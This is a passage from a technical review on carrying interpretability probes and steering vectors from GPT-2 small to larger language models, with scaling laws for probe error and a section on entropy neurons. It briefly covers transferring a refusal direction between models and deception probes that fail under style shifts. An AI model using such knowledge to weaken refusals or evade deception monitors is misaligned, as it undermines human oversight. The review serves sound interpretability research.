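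There is still a good case for the premise that larger models share GPT-2's basic architecture. In a survey updated in April 2026, Raschka describes newer models as structurally similar to GPT-2 and most of the changes as refinements. The newer models all keep a residual stream, so researchers can repeat a probing study on them almost step for step. The premise is weakest for claims about a particular neuron, head or normalisation step, because developers have changed those parts.

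### The same objective, and only more capable?

The second premise is true of base models, since developers still begin with next-token prediction. But most models that people use are then trained to follow instructions, and many also learn to reason at length before answering. GPT-2 lacks some of the resulting behaviour, such as reliably refusing harmful requests or stopping halfway through a solution to check its work.

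Later training may change a model's internals less than its behaviour. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved simple probes between base models and instruction-tuned ones. When the conversion between models was fitted on suitable prompts, the moved probes achieved on average 97% to 101% of the benefit of the target model's own probes on one set of questions, 93% to 101% on sentiment, and 61% to 92% on a set of science questions. This supports comparing GPT-2 with modern models on what their hidden states represent. It doesn't support comparing them on refusal, which the researchers left out of this comparison because base models do not refuse reliably.

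The third premise is the most doubtful, because a difference of degree can determine whether an effect appears. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's hidden states that picks out correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, using this direction changed the accuracy of their two smallest models from 37% to 34% and from 45% to 49%. It added at least 12 percentage points in all nine models with 2.6 billion parameters or more. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it worked even in the smallest model, raising accuracy from 30% to 73%. A researcher who tested only the 1-billion-parameter model, and only on ARC, would have concluded that no such direction exists.

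The white-mouse paper gives a similar warning. It trained GPT-2 small on English and on artificial versions of English, and argues that a much more powerful model might memorise the artificial rules, which would hide the difference. More data alone may have hidden one of the effects. One artificial rule put "NOT" at the start or end of a sentence depending on whether the sentence had an even or odd number of words. On 10,000 simple sentences, this roughly doubled the model's final loss compared with ordinary English. On a corpus of about 100 million words, the final loss was 3% lower than for ordinary English. The study trained only one model per condition, so some of this could be chance.

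Many properties change gradually with model size. In Trott's study, larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier, and those heads attended to the previous token more strongly. With measurements at several sizes, a researcher can fit a trend and extrapolate with some confidence. GPT-2 small alone provides only one data point, which isn't enough to fit a trend.

### Carrying a tool from one model to another

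A probe trained on GPT-2 small can't be applied directly to Llama-3.1-8B, because the probe has 768 weights and Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers. To reuse a probe, researchers fit an affine map, which multiplies a hidden state from the source model by a matrix and adds a constant offset to estimate the target model's hidden state for the same text. They fit the map without labels by running the same prompts through both models and using regression on the saved pairs of hidden states.

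Suppose the source model has two numbers per hidden state and the target has three. The matrix turns the first source number into (1, 0, 2) and the second into (0, 3, 1). A probe direction of (2, 1) then becomes

2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 5)

The offset drops out for a difference-of-means probe, because it is part of both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such maps to work. It proposes that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer learn the same underlying features, and that each model represents part of this shared set in its own coordinates. Under this hypothesis, an affine map converts one model's coordinates into another's. Bello, Das and colleagues used such a map to transfer steering vectors, which are directions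 that change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states, from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B. One of the transferred vectors made the larger model write about dogs.

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a linear map between word embeddings to transfer a steering tool from GPT-2 large to models ranging in size from GPT-2 small to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In GPT-2 small, the transferred tool scored about as well as the best earlier method. Lee and colleagues later transferred steering vectors between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, using maps fitted only to the unembedding tables.

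Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested how much is preserved when one model's hidden states are mapped into another's in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They ran text through the first half of GPT-2 small, mapped the hidden states, and ran the result through the second half of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). The loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. So the map lost very little of what the small model had computed, but the larger model's second half brought no improvement. In other pairs, the loss rose further above the smaller model's own, from 3.60 to 3.99 when Pythia-70M was joined to Pythia-160M, and from 2.52 to 3.28 when Gemma-2-2B was joined to Gemma-2-9B.

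Simple probes transferred better than whole predictions. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to mapped hidden states from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Sparse autoencoders were clearly worse after transfer, but training that started from a transferred autoencoder reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the map.

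Some features transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium better than others. Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure, in order to separate features for structure, such as the last comma in a list, from features for meaning, such as food. Structural features mostly transferred, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Two features linked to the entropy of GPT-2 small's predictions, a measure of the model's uncertainty, kept their distinctive properties in the larger model.

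### 110 pairs of models

Chen and colleagues tested transfer only within model families that share a tokenizer. Armstrong and colleagues took 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tested all 110 ordered pairs. They represented each prompt by the hidden state at its last token, so the two models in a pair did not have to split the text in the same way.

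Their maps use ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

After centring on zero, each row of X is the source model's hidden state for one prompt, and the same row of Y is the target model's. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The general version of the map was fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions in nine areas, including maths, law and programming.

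The researchers computed the correctness direction from 50 labelled questions. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from the hidden state of the right answer, then averaged these differences across questions. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction. The sentiment probe is a difference-of-means probe built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

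To score a carried tool, they compared it with the target model's own:

recovery = (carried − baseline) / (own − baseline)

For ARC, the baseline is the model's accuracy when it picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Gemma-2-9B gets 64% that way and 85% with its own correctness direction. If a carried direction reached 80%, its recovery would be 16/21, or 76%. Negative recovery means the carried direction did worse than the baseline.

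| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The task prompts were unlabelled examples of the text that the tool reads, such as film reviews for the sentiment probe. With these prompts, carried sentiment probes matched the target models' own probes, which averaged 89.5%. The ARC average with general questions alone is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −23% to 46%. Random source directions carried through the general map scored below the baseline on both question sets, so the successes did not come from the map alone.

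The researchers also transferred a direction that makes a model refuse requests. It recovered 54% of the effect with the general map and 102% after they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the correctness results, because adding the direction changed the target model's behavior. They did not use the correctness direction or the sentiment probe for steering.

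### Why the prompts matter so much

Ridge regression learns little about directions along which its training data barely varies. If the source model's states have a total squared variation of s along one of their principal directions, and the ridge penalty is λ, the map keeps a fraction s / (s + λ) of any tool's component along that direction. With λ = 1, it keeps 99% when s = 99 and 20% when s = 0.25.

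Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score, c, which is the length of the tool after this shrinkage divided by its original length. Suppose a tool of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along the well-covered direction above and 0.6 along the poorly covered one. After shrinkage the components are 0.79 and 0.12, so c is about 0.80. More importantly, the tool now points almost entirely along the first direction. The researchers prove that if two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the expected angle θ between the carried tool and the target's own obeys

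sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the tool. At full coverage, the expected angle is zero.

Coverage depends on the exact text the tool is applied to, not just its topic. The general prompts included 600 ARC questions, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. Those prompts contained only the questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. Across thousands of runs, the coverage score had a rank correlation with recovery of about 0.7 for refusal and for both question sets, and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

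This explains why *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), by three of the same researchers, found that maps fitted on one kind of reasoning problem fail on another. The newer study reproduces that failure. Maps fitted on one area had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that area and −1.94 on the other eight. An R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A single map fitted on all nine areas reached 0.47.

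Coverage may not explain every negative result. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) moved hidden states between four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found an effect on the output in only one pair (p = 0.047). With only 30 trials per pair, it could easily have missed moderate effects. Agarwal's 2026 study of steering across five models is also inconclusive. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that directions taken from another model succeeded in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% without steering. The difference between the transferred directions and the models' own was not statistically significant.

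Success at reading a property also doesn't guarantee success at steering it. In experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best directions for reading a property differed from the best ones for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to a plain difference of means. Anyone claiming that a tool transfers should therefore specify its purpose, such as reading or steering.

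### What this means for GPT-2 small

The smallest model in the 110 pairs, Llama-3.2-1B, has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Size made no difference to refusal once the map was fitted on the right prompts, and a direction from Llama-3.2-1B steered a 70B model as well as the large model's own. In *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which covers an even wider gap in size, a direction built from one solution by Qwen3-1.7B made larger Qwen3 models double-check themselves less. It shortened their output by 30% to 35% on a set of maths problems, even in a model with 235 billion parameters. Vitenko had to tune the steering strength for each model, and accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points.

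The ARC results are less encouraging. Even with task prompts, average recovery from the two smallest source models ranged from −25% to 89%, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more. A source model that barely represents which answer is correct contains little to transfer, and GPT-2 small is likely to be worse than either of the two smallest sources. Its width is also a limit, because a linear map from GPT-2 small can reach at most 768 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states and so may miss features that only the larger model has.

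A researcher with labelled sentences often doesn't need to carry a probe from the small model to the larger one. Labels for truth, grammar or sentiment describe the text, so the same sentences can train a new probe in the larger model. Carrying a probe saves the most work when labels are scarce. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that a carried ARC direction is worth about 25 labelled questions in the target model. For most GPT-2 studies, the better reason to carry a probe is to test whether the two models' representations of a property correspond, since a new probe shows only that the larger model also represents it.

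## Linear probes: what can be read from hidden states at each size

Training a new probe on each model makes it easy to compare what can be read from GPT-2 small and from a 7B model. The larger model usually gives the better probe, but the gap varies greatly between properties, and part of it can come from the number of labels or the choice of layer rather than from the models.

### Twenty models and up to a million labels

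Wu and Wei made the broadest comparison, probing 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on 32 to a million labelled examples.

Six new datasets were built because the existing ones are too easy. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that used only which words appeared in each text reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. A probe can score well on such data by detecting vocabulary, which GPT-2 small can surely do too.

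The new datasets consist of minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For the truth dataset, the researchers took facts from Wikidata and replaced each answer with one that is true of something else. For example, the true statement gives a film's original language as Hindi, and the false one gives it as Korean. Both answers are true of some films, so the word alone reveals little about the label. The researchers also tested each probe on kinds of fact missing from its training data, such as who is married to whom. The other five datasets cover harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, harmful instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, breaches of content policies, and assistants agreeing with users' false claims.

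The study compared an ordinary linear probe, which reads the last token at a single layer, with CC++, which reads every layer at every token and uses the highest score in the text after smoothing. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

### The two scaling laws

Wu and Wei measure probe error, E, which is 1 minus the AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With plenty of labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on model size:

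E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For CC++ probes of truth on Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and each doubling of model size multiplied it by about 0.86.

The other law covers smaller numbers of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end is 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels are added, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches the floor. For truth on Qwen2.5, B is 3,400, so the error falls halfway to the floor with 3,400/√N labels, which is about 4,900 at 0.5B and 400 at 72B. Because D is multiplied by √N, a model four times the size needs half as many labels to reach the same fraction.

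The formulas fit every family and task, but with different constants. In the truth tests, doubling the model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3, and B ranged from 400 to 3,400. The researchers also fitted the formulas to the smallest models in a family (at least three) and predicted the error floor of the next larger model. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Predictions of the whole learning curve, including small numbers of labels, were less accurate, and 47% were within 0.02.

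Two neighbouring sizes are not enough to measure a trend. Pairs of adjacent Qwen2.5 models gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, while sets of four consecutive models, spanning at least a factor of about ten in size, gave 0.17 to 0.25. The four GPT-2 models span a factor of 12, which is just enough to fit a law to GPT-2 itself.

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, trained probes to tell whether a prompt was about sentiment, arithmetic or facts. Accuracy was 67% for DistilGPT-2 (a compressed version of GPT-2 small), 60% for GPT-2 small and 73% for GPT-2 medium. They call this a consistent improvement with scale, which overstates the trend because GPT-2 small did worse than the smaller DistilGPT-2.

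### Extrapolating to GPT-2 small

The smallest model that Wu and Wei tested is about four times the size of GPT-2 small. The calculation below therefore extrapolates beyond the fitted range, and it treats GPT-2 as if it were a small Qwen2.5. The error floor would be

E = 0.15 × 0.124^(−0.22) ≈ 0.24

and with 1,000 labels the error would be

E = 0.24 + 0.26 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 0.352) ≈ 0.475

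This is an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same formula gives an error of 0.32, or an AUROC of 0.68. The table shows the results for other numbers of labels.

| Training labels | GPT-2 small (extrapolated) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.475 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
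| 100,000 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Suppose a researcher trains this kind of probe on GPT-2 small with 1,000 statements, tests it on another 100 true and 100 false ones, and gets an AUROC of 0.53. That is within 0.04 of 0.5, about as far as chance alone typically moves the AUROC in a test of this size. The result doesn't show that GPT-2 small has no representation of truth, because the probe may have had too few labels. The law predicts the same AUROC for a model whose probe would reach 0.74 with 100,000 labels.

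Most researchers would use the simpler last-token probe, which does better with few labels. Its learning curve is more gradual, so the label law needs an extra exponent, g:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

For the truth probe on Qwen2.5, α is 0.28, B is 304 and g is 0.61. Its error on the 0.5B model was about 0.26 even with a million labels, compared with 0.18 for CC++. Extrapolating its trend down to GPT-2 small gives an error floor of about 0.38 and an error of about 0.44 with 1,000 labels, which is an AUROC of only 0.56.

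The real figures for GPT-2 small are probably worse than the law predicts. The law was already too optimistic for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, whose CC++ probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor instead of the predicted 4,900. The amount of training also affects probe error. In OLMo-3-7B, the last-token probe's error with a million labels fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model. GPT-2 was trained on far less text than any of these models.

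### Why truth is hard for a small model

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argued that linear representations of truth emerge as models grow, and found that larger models represented truth more abstractly, in a way that applied across topics and sentence structures. But a truth direction doesn't require a large network, since *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) produced one in a toy model with a single layer. The toy model reads one statement and then completes another. If the first statement is true, parts of the hidden state cancel out and leave it smaller. Layer normalisation then scales it up, which raises the logits and makes the model more confident in its next answer.

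What GPT-2 small lacks is probably knowledge. No direction in its hidden states can mark a statement about an obscure army officer as false if the model never learned where he served. (Whether a probe can detect which facts a model knows is a separate question.)

Properties that need less factual knowledge are easier to read from hidden states. Wu and Wei needed about 600 labels for harmful requests and 310,000 for truth to reach an AUROC of 0.80 with CC++ on Qwen2.5-0.5B. One of the harmful requests asks which printer can make passable twenty pound notes, while the matching harmless request asks about stage money. A model can tell these apart if it knows what the words mean. A researcher limited to GPT-2 small will therefore have more success probing for properties like this than for factual truth.

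Instruction training also lowers probe error. With 100,000 labels, probes on the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of probes on the base models of the same size. Comparing GPT-2 small with a 7B chat model would therefore mix the effects of instruction training and size.

### When probes on larger models do worse

Larger models don't always give more reliable probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested how well deception probes worked when the style of the text changed. The probes' score rose from 0.652 at 1B to 0.759 at 4B, then fell to 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. According to the study, the 27B model followed style instructions more faithfully, so the probes relied on narrower features of style. Training the probes on more varied text fixed the problem at 27B, which suggests that the model's hidden states already contained the information.

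The study also found a more basic flaw in the probes. They almost perfectly detected prompts that encouraged deception, whether or not the model's answer was deceptive, so they may have been detecting the instruction rather than the deception.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) cites two studies of how probe results change with model size. One covered 15 models and the other 11, and they found opposite trends. So the fall in error that Wu and Wei measured may not hold for every property or every way of building a dataset. Wu and Wei also trained their probes on far more varied data than most probes are trained on.

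### Grammar

Small models do much better on grammar. Li and Kim tested 25 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, with difference-of-means probes. They fitted each probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets of sentence pairs. Each dataset covers one point of grammar, and a typical pair is "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

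The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the 67 datasets for Pythia-14M, the smallest model, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, the largest. Every model except Pythia-14M succeeded on at least 27 datasets, so GPT-2 small's success rate is at least 40%. GPT-2 small is therefore a good guide to whether larger models have a grammar direction, but not to which points of grammar that direction covers. If a probe fails on one point of grammar in GPT-2 small, it may still succeed on that point in a 7B model.

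Which method worked better also depended on model size. The researchers tested how often the probe gave the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher score, and how often the model gave it the higher probability. In small models the probe tended to do worse, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In large ones it could do better, by up to 6.9 points. Researchers who tested only small models would probably have dismissed the probe.

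Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a grammar probe might be detecting probability instead. To test this, Li and Kim fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and almost all the probes that had worked before still did, except in the smallest models. They also removed from each probe the directions it shared with properties such as plausibility and truth. This again weakened the probes most in the smallest models. These checks are therefore more important for a grammar probe on a GPT-2-sized model than for one on an 8B model.

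In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions for six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Probes trained on this data separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences written by linguists better than the models' probabilities did. Probes trained on English also worked in Swedish, with an AUROC of 0.69 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B.

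The information was spread widely through the hidden states. Probes still worked well when they read only about ten numbers chosen from across all the layers, and even small random subsets contained some of the information. A property stored this redundantly does not need a wide hidden state, which is encouraging for work on GPT-2 small.

### Remembering which item goes with which

Grammar becomes gradually more readable from hidden states as models grow, but some properties seem to appear suddenly. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied binding, the ability to keep track of which item goes with which. Each prompt assigned tasks to six names, continued with some distracting text, and ended with "The task for [name] is:", where [name] was one of the six. The probe had to pick the right task from 25 possibilities using the hidden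 state at the last token.

A random guess would be right 4% of the time. A probe that detected which six tasks appeared in the prompt, but not who had which, would be right 16.7% of the time. The researchers used this stricter baseline.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and 410M | Near or below 16.7% |
| Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 6.9B | 65% to 71% |

The study did not include GPT-2 small, but at 124 million parameters it would probably fail too. Tests limited to models below 500 million parameters would show no improvement with size and give no reason to expect the jump at 1 billion.

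1B may not be a sharp threshold, because the study tested no model between 410M and 1B and only one training run at each size. It also didn't test whether more labels would help the smaller models, a serious gap given how many labels small models needed in the truth tests. But a separate version of the experiment supports the main result. During training, accuracy showed no clear improvement at 410M but rose from 26% to 97% at 1.4B.

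In that version, the finished 1.4B model answered 61% of the prompts correctly, and the probe found the right task in 95% of the prompts that the model got wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether this gap meant that the hidden state contained task information missing from the model's output. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits of the 25 tasks, with differently worded prompts for training and testing. On the model's errors, the hidden state gave no detectable advantage. Both decoders also did poorly, with accuracies of 14% and 18%. Each had only 20 training examples per task, but the low accuracy suggests that a probe's performance on familiar wording may not carry over to new wording.

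### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to show how much a probe could learn without any help from the property of interest. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the formula for the result, known as selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

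If researchers shuffle the labels across sentences, the control probe has no pattern to learn and should score about 50% on new sentences when there are two equally common classes. A higher score suggests a problem with the data split. A tougher control gives each word a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed by memorising words. If a probe identifies nouns with 95% accuracy but also scores 85% on the random word labels, its selectivity is only 10 points, and much of its success may come from recognising individual words.

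Sometimes the shortcut is a token's position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the outcome the probes had to predict was more common early in a chain of reasoning than late. The study therefore shuffled labels only among hidden states at the same position, so the control probe could use only position. The real probes outscored the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B. This kind of control is especially useful for GPT-2 because of its position vectors.

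The answer can also be predictable from the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a comparison classifier on short sequences of characters from the text, with no access to the language model. If that classifier is as accurate as the probe, the hidden states have not improved the prediction beyond what the text alone allows.

Wu and Wei ran no control tasks and relied on minimal pairs to remove such shortcuts, which worked imperfectly. For example, one true statement in their test set gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as Gen'ichi, and the false version gives it as Angelo. A classifier that looked only at single statements reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names. Wu and Wei kept these items in the test set, so some of the probes' success at detecting truth may come from spelling.

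A weak baseline can be as misleading as a missing control. When Ravulapalli and Chadha probed four code models for the final value of a variable, three did about three times as well as random guessing. But all four did only 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as guessing among the values already in the prompt.

### Width

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, while one on GPT-2 small has 768. The larger probe can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so comparing the two models this way might seem unfair.

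Larger models don't seem harder to probe, even though their wider hidden states give the probe more weights to fit. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to 72B, the hidden state grows from 896 to 8,192 dimensions, but the number of labels the last-token probe needed to get halfway to its floor fell from about 1,800 to 15. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a small neural network with 256 hidden units, the average AUROC across 13 models changed by only 0.001.

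It is harder to tell whether larger models give better probes because they are wider or because they have learned more. Across all families and tasks, width predicted CC++ error about as well as parameter count did. Qwen2.5-14B and 32B help separate the two explanations because both have a width of 5,120. On all six tasks, the 32B model needed fewer labels to reach a CC++ error of 0.10, for example 9,900 instead of 17,000 on truth. Width can't explain that difference, but the number of layers might, since CC++ reads 64 layers in the 32B model and 48 in the 14B.

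Researchers can also equalise the widths. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* includes a control that uses a random projection, multiplying each hidden state by a fixed matrix of random numbers to compress it to 64 numbers. Doing this for both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B would give each probe 64 weights. The comparison would not be perfectly fair, because compressing Llama's 4,096 numbers to 64 can lose more information than compressing GPT-2's 768.

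### Which layer to compare

Researchers usually compare layers by relative depth, because layer 8 is two thirds of the way through GPT-2 small but only a quarter of the way through Llama-3.1-8B. In all seven Qwen2.5 models, the best layer for probing truth was between 64% and 80% of the way through, from layer 16 of 24 in the smallest to layer 64 of 80 in the largest. The same range in GPT-2 small would be roughly layers 8 to 10, but that is only a starting point, since Wang and colleagues found that middle layers generally worked best for grammar.

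Probing only the last layer can exaggerate the effect of model size. In Wu and Wei's truth tests with 100,000 labels, using the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by 0.084 in the 0.5B model but only 0.018 in the 72B model. Li and Kim used only the last layer for all 25 models. If the same pattern holds for grammar, their results understate what the small models represent, and some of the rise from 13% to 94% comes from the choice of layer.

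Trying every layer and reporting the best can favour larger models if the researcher picks the layer on the test data, because chance inflates the best of 80 noisy scores more than the best of 12. With 200 test sentences and no real signal, the best-scoring layer would reach an AUROC of about 0.57 in a 12-layer model and 0.60 in an 80-layer one if the layers' errors were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real bias is smaller. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this bias. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their earlier results because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy.

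Which tokens the probe reads also matters, and the best choice depends on the number of labels. On three Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei compared a probe that read only the last token with one that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64. The last-token probe did better with 100 labels, but the probe with learned weights did better by 0.025 to 0.046 with 10,000.

### Outlier dimensions and the first token

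A few of the numbers in GPT-2's hidden states are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the most extreme values always occur in the same few dimensions. In GPT-2 they appear only at the first token, while in LLaMA2-7B they also appear at the first full stop or line break. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that GPT-2 medium also has outlier dimensions at every position, though the largest values are again at the first token.

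The first token causes problems when researchers probe single words, because a one-token word is itself the first token. It also causes problems when they average hidden states over a sentence. Suppose a dimension is 3,000 at the first token and about 0 everywhere else. Its average is 375 over eight tokens and 300 over ten, so the average depends on the sentence's length. If the true statements in a dataset are slightly longer than the false ones, a probe can use this average to separate them.

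This can also distort comparisons between models. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special marker at the start of the text, so the first-token values fall on that marker. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't do this by default, so they fall on the first real word. The simplest solution is to start every input with GPT-2's end-of-text token, or to leave the first token out of the analysis.

Outliers at later tokens need a different remedy. For example, a hidden state might contain two numbers. The first has a standard deviation of 50 and carries no information. The second has a standard deviation of 1, and its average differs by 1 between true and false statements. With 100 statements of each kind, the averages of the first number will typically differ by about 7 by chance. A difference-of-means probe would have weights of about (7, 1), so its score would depend almost entirely on the first number.

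Dividing each dimension of the hidden states by its standard deviation in the training data solves this problem. In the example, it shrinks the chance difference from 7 to 0.14 and leaves the real difference at 1. Centring the hidden states, as Li and Kim did, doesn't solve the problem because it only removes a constant offset. Wu and Wei standardised the hidden states by dividing in this way for their last-token probes. The scaling also matters for logistic regression, because the usual penalty on large weights favours dimensions with large values, where a small weight has a big effect.

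## Next-token confidence: entropy, calibration and the neurons that adjust them

Very large values in a hidden state affect the model as well as the probe. GPT-2's final LayerNorm divides the hidden state by its standard deviation before the unembedding computes the logits, so a component that adds a large enough vector shrinks both the rest of the hidden state and the logits. GPT-2 small has a few neurons like this, and researchers have since found similar ones in models more than 50 times its size.

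### Lower confidence, same prediction

Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons entropy neurons in earlier work on GPT-2. Stolfo and colleagues searched the last MLP of GPT-2 small for neurons with large output weights that push every logit by about the same amount. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so such a neuron should barely change the probabilities. To measure how even the push is, they computed the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights and each token's row of the unembedding, then took the variance across the vocabulary. Training normally includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, so a neuron that keeps large weights but has no visible effect on the logits is probably useful in some other way.

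A large vector can have so little effect because the unembedding turns some directions in the hidden state into almost no difference between logits. A singular value decomposition finds 768 perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the unembedding turns each one into differences between logits. In GPT-2 small, these strengths, called singular values, drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after the drop. The neurons' output still counts towards the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by.

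As an invented example, suppose the hidden state has a standard deviation of 10 and produces logits of 5, 3 and 1 for three tokens. An entropy neuron adds a vector with a standard deviation of 7.5 in the ignored directions. If the two are uncorrelated, the new standard deviation is

√(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5

and LayerNorm leaves the rest of the hidden state at 10/12.5, or 0.8, of its previous size. The logits shrink by the same factor (leaving aside LayerNorm's learned offsets).

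| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2.4, 0.8 |
| Probabilities | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Loss if the first token is correct | 0.143 | 0.217 |
| Loss if the second token is correct | 2.143 | 1.817 |

The neuron does not change the order of the tokens. It raises the loss by 0.074 nats when the model's top-ranked token is correct, and lowers it by 0.326 nats when the second-ranked token is correct.

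One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in the last layer, shows this pattern on real text. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average. The loss then fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly, but rose sharply on some where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's extra activation had reduced the loss.

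The neuron is especially active on repeated text, where the model becomes very confident that the repetition will continue. The researchers repeated 100 tokens of ordinary text and held neuron 2378 at its first-pass average during the second pass, which cut the entropy by up to 70%. In natural text with a repeated run of six tokens, the largest drop was 20%. The artificial test was useful for finding the effect, but the neuron matters less in ordinary use than that test suggests.

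### Total effect and direct effect

To check that the effect really goes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron in two ways. In the first, they replaced the neuron's activation with its average and let LayerNorm recompute its divisor, which gives the total effect on the loss. In the second, they made the same replacement but held the divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share of the effect that passes through LayerNorm is then

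1 − direct effect / total effect

In the example above, if the neuron were removed while the divisor was held at 12.5, the logits would stay at 4, 2.4 and 0.8, so the direct effect would be zero and the share would be 100%.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small had total and direct effects of about the same size. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of it. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that multiplies a component's output by the unembedding while treating LayerNorm's divisor as fixed, would miss most of these neurons' effect.

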